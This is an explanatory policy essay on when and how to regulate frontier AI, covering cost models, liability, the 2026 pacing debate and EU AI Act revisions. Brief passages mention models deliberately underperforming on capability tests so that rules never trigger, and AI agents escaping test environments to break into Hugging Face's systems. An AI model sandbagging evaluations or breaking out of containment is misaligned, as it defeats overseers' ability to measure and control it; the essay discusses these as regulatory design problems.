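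Suppose a severe risk is real with probability *p*. If it is real and nobody acts, it causes 40 units of harm in a first period and 60 in a second. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the risk is real. A government can then make a well-informed rule that costs 3 units and prevents 80% of the remaining harm. A rule made earlier prevents only 60% of the harm while it applies.

If the government waits and the risk is real, it suffers the full loss of 40 in the first period. In the second period, it pays 3 for the new rule and loses 12, the 20% of 60 that the rule does not prevent, for a total of 55. If the risk is not real, waiting causes no loss, so the expected loss is 55*p*.

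A fixed early rule stays the same in both periods and costs 4 whether or not the risk is real. If the risk is real, 40 of the 100 units of harm still occur. A cheaper early rule costs 1.5 and gives the same protection at first, but the government replaces it with the well-informed rule if the risk proves real.

| Policy | Cost in any case | First period, if the risk is real | Second period, if the risk is real | Expected loss | Loss at *p* = 10% |
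|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 3 + 12 | 55*p* | 5.5 |
| Fixed early rule | 4 | 16 | 24 | 4 + 40*p* | 8 |
| Cheap early rule that can be revised | 1.5 | 16 | 3 + 12 | 1.5 + 31*p* | 4.6 |

At a probability of 10%, the revisable rule is best and the fixed rule is worst. To find where an early rule starts to beat waiting, set the two losses equal. For the revisable rule,

1.5 + 31*p* = 55*p*, so *p* = 1.5 / 24 = 6.25%

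and for the fixed rule,

4 + 40*p* = 55*p*, so *p* = 4 / 15, or about 27%.

Someone who estimates a 15% chance of danger should therefore support the rule that is easy to revise and oppose the one that is fixed. Two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about a bill if one expects Congress to revise it and the other doesn't.

Collingridge worried about entrenchment, which strengthens the case for acting early. Suppose that after a delay the later rule prevents only 50% of the remaining harm, because companies have built their products around the dangerous practice. The total loss from waiting is then 40 + 3 + 30 = 73 if the risk is real, or 73*p* in expectation. If the early rule has stopped the practice from taking hold, the revised rule still prevents 80% of the remaining harm. The revisable rule now beats waiting when *p* is above 1.5 / 42, or about 3.6%, and the fixed rule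 beats waiting when *p* is above about 12%.

Other changes favour waiting. If nobody ever revises the cheap rule, it leaves 40 units of harm instead of 31, and the break-even rises from 6.25% to 10%. If the rule prevents only 20% of the harm in the first period because lawmakers aimed it at the wrong design, the break-even rises to almost 19%.

The timing of the harm matters even more. If all the harm comes in the first period, the expected harm from waiting is 100*p*, and the cheap rule is better when *p* is above 2.5%. If all the harm comes in the second period, waiting is always better because the government can learn the truth before anyone suffers. This is close to the disagreement between Amodei, who thinks in months, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who think in decades.

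A serious weakness of the example is that nobody knows *p*. Fry's objection to risk labels applies here too, and Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar one in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). A government would only have to judge whether *p* is above or below about 6%, which is easier than estimating it exactly, but experts' estimates for the worst outcomes fall on both sides of 6%, and some experts would refuse to give a number. The example also treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 1, which many people would reject if the 100 stood for human extinction.

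### Two tests from history

Critics of early regulation often cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model of the market, they estimated that the law would reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy.

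*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States. After the law took effect, the European companies received less money relative to the American ones. This comparison can overstate the loss, because some investors may have moved money from Europe to America, which would lower the European figure and raise the American one.

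These studies are good evidence that a broad rule can be expensive, but they apply only partly to frontier AI. The GDPR covers almost anyone who handles personal data, including a student with one app, while SB 53's main duties apply to a few companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Some of the lost apps may also have relied on data that their users would have preferred to keep private. The GDPR was also not really an early rule, since the EU had regulated data protection since 1995, so the studies measure the cost of a broad and demanding law rather than the cost of acting early.

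Supporters of precaution cite Hansen and Tickner's study of false alarms in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). The researchers examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated something harmless, and judged that only four were false alarms: the American campaign against swine flu in 1976, warnings about the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to a maize disease. In most of the other cases, the risk was real, scientists had not yet settled the question, or no government had regulated.

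Four out of 88 is not the error rate of early rules in general, because Hansen and Tickner started from a list of accusations and so left out any rule that did needless damage but drew no criticism. Unsettled cases could also still turn out to be false alarms. False alarms are hard to prove, because a rule that keeps a product off the market also prevents anyone from learning that the product was safe.

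Most of the cases concerned chemicals, food, medicine and the environment, where scientists can often study the same substance for decades. An AI developer may replace its model within months, so a rule can become outdated even if the original alarm was justified. The study gives regulators reason to question a company's complaint about a false alarm, since such complaints are often wrong, but it can't show that a particular AI rule would be worth its cost.

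### When can liability replace early rules?

If companies had to pay for all the damage they cause, they would have a reason to prevent it without instructions from a regulator. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation on four points to work out when this incentive is enough.

| Condition | Which approach it favours | Application to AI |
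|---|---|---|
| The company knows more about the risk than the regulator does | Liability | Developers usually know their models best |
| The company could not pay for all the harm | Early rules | A catastrophe could cost more than the developer is worth |
| The company might escape a lawsuit | Early rules | Victims may not know that AI was involved, or which firm was at fault |
| Running the system is expensive | Liability | Courts act only after harm, while inspectors cost money every year |

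Liability works well when an airline's chatbot gives a passenger the wrong fare rules, because the passenger knows what happened and whom to sue, and the airline can pay. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement suggests that liability can also work for much larger sums.

Holding developers liable after harm occurs works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and a $300 million safeguard would remove the danger. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society gains if the company buys the safeguard. But the company can't lose more than the $20 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. If it considered only its own money, it wouldn't buy the safeguard. A law could require insurance, but few insurers would cover the full $100 billion.

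Liability also gives a developer little reason to worry about near misses. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and did little financial damage, so a claim for compensation would be small. But it was a sign of a much larger danger, and an ex ante rule can require the developer to correct such a fault before a more capable model repeats it.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, argues that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies, and he objects to replacing liability with an approval process (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). His objection is reasonable, since a company with a government certificate may tell a court that it did all the law required.

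The EU has strengthened liability while keeping the AI Act's early rules for developers. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, a victim of faulty software will have to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not that the company was careless.

Amodei also wants both safety regulation and liability. In his November essay, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that liability alone will not ensure safety. His version of liability is narrower than the EU's, because he would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but insufficient, since companies' incentives don't match the public's. Leicht thinks liability law works fairly well for ordinary products, but that responsibility is hard to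 assign when an AI agent acts largely on its own.

### The pacing debate of 2026

In 2026 the debate shifted from timing to speed. On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives, and Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324 a few days later.

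The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories feared that AI research done by AI could move too fast for people to understand or control the results, and they wanted society to be able to gain time. In Collingridge's terms, they wanted governments to prepare a means of control before anyone was sure they would need it.

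They also said they had not slowed down themselves because each company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race each other. By racing, a company can win customers from a rival that slows down and avoid falling behind a rival that races. Each therefore races, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with the result they like less.

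An agreement between the companies might solve this, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei wrote in his September essay that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Sacks replied that the companies wanted antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel". He wrote that if they feared superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. He told CBS News that the fears were becoming "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

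Some lawmakers sided with the employees. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators who led the drafting of three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to work together. They thought coordinating the pace of development was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but two months later VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

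#### What Amodei proposed in November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, argues that companies should slow down but not stop. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. He wants a federal law based on five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

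- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or first use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test these models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
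- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- The law would moderate how quickly abilities advance across the whole industry.

Anthropic has adopted the waiting period, but for 14 days instead of 60. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. The shorter waiting period fits the prisoner's dilemma, since a company can more easily accept a long wait if its competitors have to wait too.

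Some critics think the plan is too weak. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put the waiting period into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was nearly as good. Amodei had hoped in September to gain "an extra year or two". The result depends on one speculative model of how AI will speed up research, and it leaves out anything the fifth principle might add. Still, it suggests that delaying each AI model by two months might not slow the whole field by much.

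Others worry that any American delay would help China. Amodei would combine the rules with stricter controls on chip exports, a block on Chinese access to foreign data centres and better protection of model weights. If those controls fail, slowing down becomes riskier. Amodei and supporters of faster development therefore both need evidence for their opposing views on whether the controls will work.

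Leading companies do not all want the same limits. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely.

### Is it regulatory capture?

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry shapes rules, or influences the agency that enforces them, to its own advantage. A company can do this by resisting regulation or by asking for rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. Sacks called Amodei's November plan an obvious case of this second kind of "regulatory capture." As with the lower compute threshold, he argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs. He added that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are developing.

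The point about fixed costs is sound. A compliance team that costs $10 million a year would take 2% of revenue at a firm with $500 million in sales and 0.02% at one with $50 billion. How far this applies to Amodei's plan depends on the threshold. His principles concern frontier models, so a business that adapts one for its accountants would probably be exempt. VandeHei and Allen say that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting small models would spare small firms but leave that risk unaddressed.

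People who favour strict regulation make the accusation too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's September proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent without government enforcement. He writes that Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the staff at the next desk will eventually apply to join them. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

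Amodei's November essay answers part of this criticism. He asks Congress to make evaluators' access compulsory and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He would also leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies open to lawsuits, neither of which obviously helps Anthropic. However, the bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress weeks earlier would have overridden some state laws, so lawmakers have reason to compare the essay with the text the company supports.

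Sacks and Karpf have the same suspicion, but Sacks would leave safety to developers, customers and the courts, while Karpf wants public officials to write and enforce the rules. A proposal can serve its author and still be good policy, so lawmakers can't choose between them on motive alone. They can learn more by asking who would pay for a rule, who would write the tests and who could refuse to publish the results. New York, for example, will charge large developers for the cost of its new AI office. Congress could fund evaluators the same way, so their salaries would not depend on the company they inspect.

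## How can a law keep up with changing technology?

The EU's AI Act became partly outdated while lawmakers were still writing it. The European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems by use. It classed software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not spam filters, and a chatbot that could do both tasks had no obvious place in the scheme.

Governments had noticed this gap before chatbots were widely known. On 6 December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a negotiating text that mentioned general-purpose AI but left most of the details to the Commission. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) report in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the European Parliament adopted a text in June 2023 with separate definitions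 for large "foundation models" and general-purpose systems, and that the subject remained among the most disputed in the negotiations until a 36-hour session produced a compromise on 8 December 2023.

The final law took effect on 1 August 2024 with a loose definition of a general-purpose model and a precise compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Six weeks later, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model that got much of its ability from reinforcement learning and extra computation when answering. Hacker and colleagues write that such advances challenged the threshold before the EU had properly put it into practice. The loose definition has kept up better because it covers reasoning models and agents without amendment.

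### What the 2026 omnibus changed, and why

The EU amended the Act through an "omnibus", a law that changes several others at once. This law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems would have begun. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

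The official reason for this delay is that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies need, and member states were late in setting up the authorities to enforce the rules. New technology explains little of the delay, since hiring software was already on the high-risk list in 2021.

Companies had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters "there is no pause", according to Zawya's *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*. The Commission proposed a delay that November. The standards were late, so the reversal does not prove that lobbying worked. But missing standards cannot explain why the omnibus also softened the duty to train staff in AI, gave mid-sized companies concessions meant for small ones and exempted machinery from most of the Act. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*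 presents the law as part of a campaign to cut regulation and make Europe more competitive. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of that campaign came from company pressure and how much from governments' worries about growth.

| Change to the Act | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Rules for general-purpose models, added in 2022 and 2023 | New technology |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | New technology and its rapid spread |
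| Later dates for high-risk systems | Missing standards and authorities, with companies also pressing for delay |
| Lighter training duties, concessions for mid-sized firms, exemption for machinery | Competitiveness policy and complaints from industry |

Better drafting can help with the first two changes. It would not have finished the standards any sooner.

### Principles first, rules later

A *principle* sets a goal, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and lets companies work out how to reach it. A *rule* prescribes conduct, such as testing every model with a named protocol. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but take more work to enforce, because someone has to judge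 each case. A single law can combine the two, as the EU's code of practice does by setting reporting deadlines in days but letting developers define acceptable risk.

For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers apply them, and moving towards rules over time. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have different interests from the public. They also assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's practices are adequate, and that developers can cope with some legal uncertainty. Anyone who rejects these assumptions has reason to prefer more rules from the start.

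The assumptions also suggest that a duty is ready to become a rule once regulators understand the danger and engineers largely agree on the remedy. Keeping frontier training off the live internet may have reached that point after the escapes of July and September 2026, but setting an acceptable level of cyber risk has not.

The weakest assumption behind regulating by principles is that regulators can judge whether a company has adequately met them. If an agency has too few experts to challenge a company's account of how it meets a principle, the company is in effect regulating itself. Schuett and colleagues therefore want governments to build up their regulators urgently.

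The new EU ban on sexual deepfakes shows how a principle works in practice. It covers tools intended to make such images, and any other generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them unless its provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals list current examples of safeguards, including refusal training and filters, and link adequacy to the state of the art, so providers will have to do more as methods improve, without a new law. But a small company cannot be sure beforehand that its filter is good enough.

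### Codes of practice

A law can leave the details most likely to change to a code of practice. Experts wrote the EU's code for general-purpose models in less than a year, and a later group could revise it without a vote in Parliament. But the AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, and the Commission did not publish it until 10 July, about three weeks before the Act's duties for these models began.

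The code is easy to change because it has only "limited legal effect", in the words of the EU's omnibus. The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and so give it general validity across the EU. Companies can decline to sign a version they find too strict, which limits how demanding a code can become.

### Powers to change a number without a new statute

Legislatures can let an agency amend specified parts of a law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold through a *delegated act*. It first consults experts and then adopts a text. Parliament and the Council cannot amend the text, but either can block it by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

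The Commission received this power for five years from August 2024. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time. EU treaties allow such powers only for "non-essential" parts of a law. The Commission can therefore add a high-risk use by itself only if the use falls within the eight areas already on the list and is at least as risky as the uses already listed, while any new ban requires new legislation.

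A delegated act is not always much faster than a statute. The omnibus, which lawmakers treated as urgent, took eight months from proposal to publication, and the objection period for a delegated act can alone last up to six months. The larger advantage is political, because the Commission can correct one number without reopening the whole law to companies and governments that want other changes.

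An agency may also leave its power unused. The Commission's threshold is still 10²⁵, although Hacker and colleagues describe it as already under scrutiny. By contrast, California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. The department will presumably have to consider Kaplan's disclosure that most of the year's Claude models fall below the state's threshold.

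### Review and expiry dates

A review clause requires someone to check whether a law still works. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must review the AI Act's bans and its list of high-risk uses every year, and the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

The European Commission published the first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026. To prepare it, officials consulted member states, received 547 responses from companies and others, and sorted 3,791 incidents that an OECD database had collected between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30% deserved a closer look. From these, the Commission identified one likely gap in the bans: sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material.

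Negotiators had agreed to ban both about two weeks earlier. The review relied on incidents that were at least a year old, and the public scandal over Grok's images in January had probably done more to persuade lawmakers. Most of the governments consulted had told the Commission that it was too soon to amend the lists because enforcement had not begun. One government suggested banning AI systems intended to create or spread malware. The Commission thought existing law covered the danger and set the idea aside for monitoring, along with concerns about AI companions.

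The yearly review also leaves out the duties of general-purpose model providers, the part of the Act most exposed to technical change. The Commission can propose amending these duties at any time, but it doesn't have to evaluate them until 2029.

An expiry date, or *sunset clause*, is stronger, because the rule lapses unless the legislature renews it. But renewal can become a formality. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020 when Congress could not agree on renewing them, so a sunset clause can also end a rule that many lawmakers still want. Expiry dates are better suited to a compute threshold, which will almost certainly need replacing, than to a lasting duty such as protecting whistleblowers.

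### Conditional rules

Lawmakers pass a *conditional rule* in advance, and it takes effect only when a specified event occurs. The European Commission's original proposal for the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) contained one. Duties for high-risk AI systems would have started a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available. For stand-alone systems, the delay was six months, and the duties would have begun by 2 December 2027 even without that confirmation.

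The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Parliament rejected the condition in a vote of 569 to 45 and wanted fixed dates instead "to ensure predictability and legal certainty". Under the condition, a company could have learned only six months ahead when its duties would begin. The final law dropped the condition and kept the latest possible date. If lawmakers found this condition too uncertain, they would be even less likely to accept one that depends on what AI can do, because it is much harder to establish whether a model is dangerous than whether a standard exists.

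Leicht doubts that conditional rules can work for AI at all. A condition that depends on an expert panel's judgement is too vague for companies to plan around. If the condition depends on a particular test, developers can manipulate the result, either by training a model for the test or by making the model underperform so that the rule never applies. He also sees a political difficulty, because voters reward lawmakers for dealing with a problem, and a conditional rule may do nothing for years.

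If a law depended on one test run by the developer, the developer could avoid it by making the model fail. The best solution is for the law to list several triggers and apply if any of them occurs. Some triggers, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, would be hard for the developer to hide. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies tighten their controls automatically when they see certain capabilities, patterns of incidents or signs of misuse, though nobody has tried this scheme. The regulator could also use unpublished tests, penalise deliberate underperformance and set a date on which the duty begins even if no trigger has occurred.

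Companies' own safety frameworks already use conditions. OpenAI's pause over Astra in August shows that a condition based on capability can change a company's behaviour, although OpenAI wrote the condition and judged the result itself.

To earn political credit, lawmakers can combine a conditional duty with one that starts immediately, such as incident reporting. Leicht's point about measurement is harder to answer. Several weak indicators are more difficult to manipulate than one, but all of them can still miss a new kind of danger.

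### One duty written three ways

Suppose a legislature wanted developers to test for dangerous cyber capability and passed the law in early 2024. It could have written any of these:

- **Fixed rule:** Before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the developer must run 40 listed hacking exercises and report the score.
- **Principle:** A developer must use the best available methods to find out whether any model it builds could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, and must keep the risk acceptably low.
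- **Conditional rule:** Once any model can take over a realistic practice network without human help, in a test run by the government, every frontier developer must test its models before its own staff use them, on computers with no route to the internet.

A law that used a fixed list of hacking tasks to identify the most dangerous models would have looked sensible in 2024, but the list would have been almost useless for that purpose by February 2026. Cybench, a collection of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, appeared in August 2024, and the best model then solved 17.5% of them without hints. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of them with repeated attempts.

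| Version | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Clear and cheap, with useful scores | Scores rise, but say little about long operations by agents | Top models score about the same, and most new Claude models are exempt |
| Principle | Nobody agrees on what an adequate test is | Covers reasoning models and agents without amendment | Covers unreleased models, but a company can dispute what the principle required |
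| Conditional rule | No cost and no protection | Lawyers argue over whether a largely automated attack is enough | Applies, if the government tests the right model in time |

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a hard case for all three, because OpenAI was testing for this capability when it happened. The fixed rule would not have applied to an unreleased model, and running the listed exercises would not have contained the agents. Under the principle, a regulator could have argued that OpenAI had failed to keep the risk acceptably low, but probably only after the break-in. OpenAI could have cited its extensive testing as proof that it took the duty seriously.

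Only the conditional rule required isolated computers, and whether it could have prevented the attack would have depended on when it took effect. Suppose Anthropic's Mythos had met the condition in April 2026. If the law gave companies six months to adapt, as the Commission proposed for high-risk systems, the requirement would have begun in October, three months after the break-in. If it had applied within a month, it might have prevented the attack, but developers would have had only weeks to rebuild their test environments.

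The best law would probably have combined a general principle from the start, a list of tests that an agency could replace every few months, and a strict isolation rule ready to take effect at short notice. It would also have needed officials who understood the tests well enough to replace them.

### Learning through sandboxes

Officials can gain that understanding through a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised programme in which a company tries out a product for a limited time with a regulator's advice. It is different from the isolated computers, also called sandboxes, in which developers test models. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith will not be fined under the AI Act, but it remains liable for damage to other people.

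The Act required every member state to have a sandbox by August 2026, but the omnibus postponed this by a year. The omnibus also lets the AI Office run a sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller firms. The Commission hopes that sandboxes will reveal gaps in the law.

Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016, and *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after they entered. The study did not test whether the regulator wrote better rules or customers were safer. Officials who spend months helping a company may also come to want it to succeed. A sandbox for products is of little use against accidents during training, unless developers let officials in at that stage.

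### Licensed private evaluators

Governments could also license private organisations to do the testing, as Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose in *Regulatory Markets*. The government decides what result it wants, such as an upper limit on some risk, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Developers have to hire one of them. The private regulators compete, can pay higher salaries than a ministry can, and can update a test in weeks, while the legislature keeps control of the goal. Amodei's November plan would similarly let licensed outsiders test frontier models.

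Developers who can choose their own certifiers may hire the most lenient ones. European law on medical devices has long relied on private certifiers whom the manufacturer chooses and pays. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of the French company PIP, which for years secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The certifier announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. Hundreds of thousands of women had the implants when French authorities withdrew them from the market in 2010.

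A government can reduce this danger by assigning evaluators to developers, repeating a sample of the evaluators' tests and cancelling licences. All of these measures require the government to employ experts. Licensing lets it employ fewer of them, but they must be good enough to catch a private evaluator's mistakes.

### How often do governments plan to revise their rules?

The worked example of early and late rules showed that a rule that can be revised is worth much less if nobody revises it. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for *planned adaptation* in American health, safety and environmental regulation. A programme qualified if it revised its rules when relevant knowledge appeared and also took steps to produce that knowledge. Only five of the 32 programmes they examined did both.

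Air pollution law is the best-known success. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years, with advice from independent scientists. In 1971 the agency limited the total amount of dust and soot in the air. In 1987 it replaced that with a limit on particles under 10 micrometres, and in 1997 it added one for particles under 2.5 micrometres, after research linked fine particles to early deaths. The agency changed what it measured as well as the limit, and an AI regulator would have to do the same if training compute stopped being a useful guide to danger.

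Even under this programme, sixteen years passed between the first standard and the second. The agency completed the 1997 revision only after the American Lung Association sued it and a court set a deadline. A review date worked because outsiders could enforce it, whereas no court can order an agency to use a power that the law leaves to its discretion.

The survey offers only limited guidance for regulating AI. It was a first look at one country, not a full census, and it did not show that the five adaptive programmes saved more lives or money than the others. Research on particles also builds up over decades, but AI changes faster. An AI regulator that reviewed its tests every five years would have used the same tests from 2021 to 2026.

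### The price of flexibility

A law that is easier to change is also harder to predict. A developer may plan its computing a year or more ahead, so it needs to know which duties will apply when training ends. Like other compliance costs, this uncertainty burdens small firms most, and a start-up may avoid building anything near the threshold.

Officials also gain discretion, because they must decide whether a safeguard is adequate, a condition has been met or an evaluator deserves a licence. Companies have a strong interest in these decisions and most of the relevant knowledge, while few voters will ever hear about them. Lobbying a legislature is at least partly public, but companies can usually discuss the wording of a guideline with officials in private, and frequent revision gives them more chances to do so.

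In the EU, Parliament loses some control over the AI Act's rules when the Commission updates them. To block a delegated act, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not just of those who vote, so members who are absent effectively support it. The Commission can change its guidelines without a vote. Gstrein and colleagues question the Act's democratic legitimacy, and Hacker and colleagues cite a similar concern that a term as vague as "systemic risk" leaves political choices to officials.

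Since the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If Congress wants an agency to update a compute threshold or replace a test, it would be wise to grant that power explicitly.

Defenders of flexible rules can answer that rigid laws also transfer power to people nobody elected. When a fixed threshold goes out of date, the companies that have learned to train models below it effectively decide which models the law covers. Legislatures can also limit what they delegate. They could let an agency lower a threshold by no more than a factor of ten without a vote, require it to publish its evidence and name the companies it consulted, and let outsiders sue if it misses a review.
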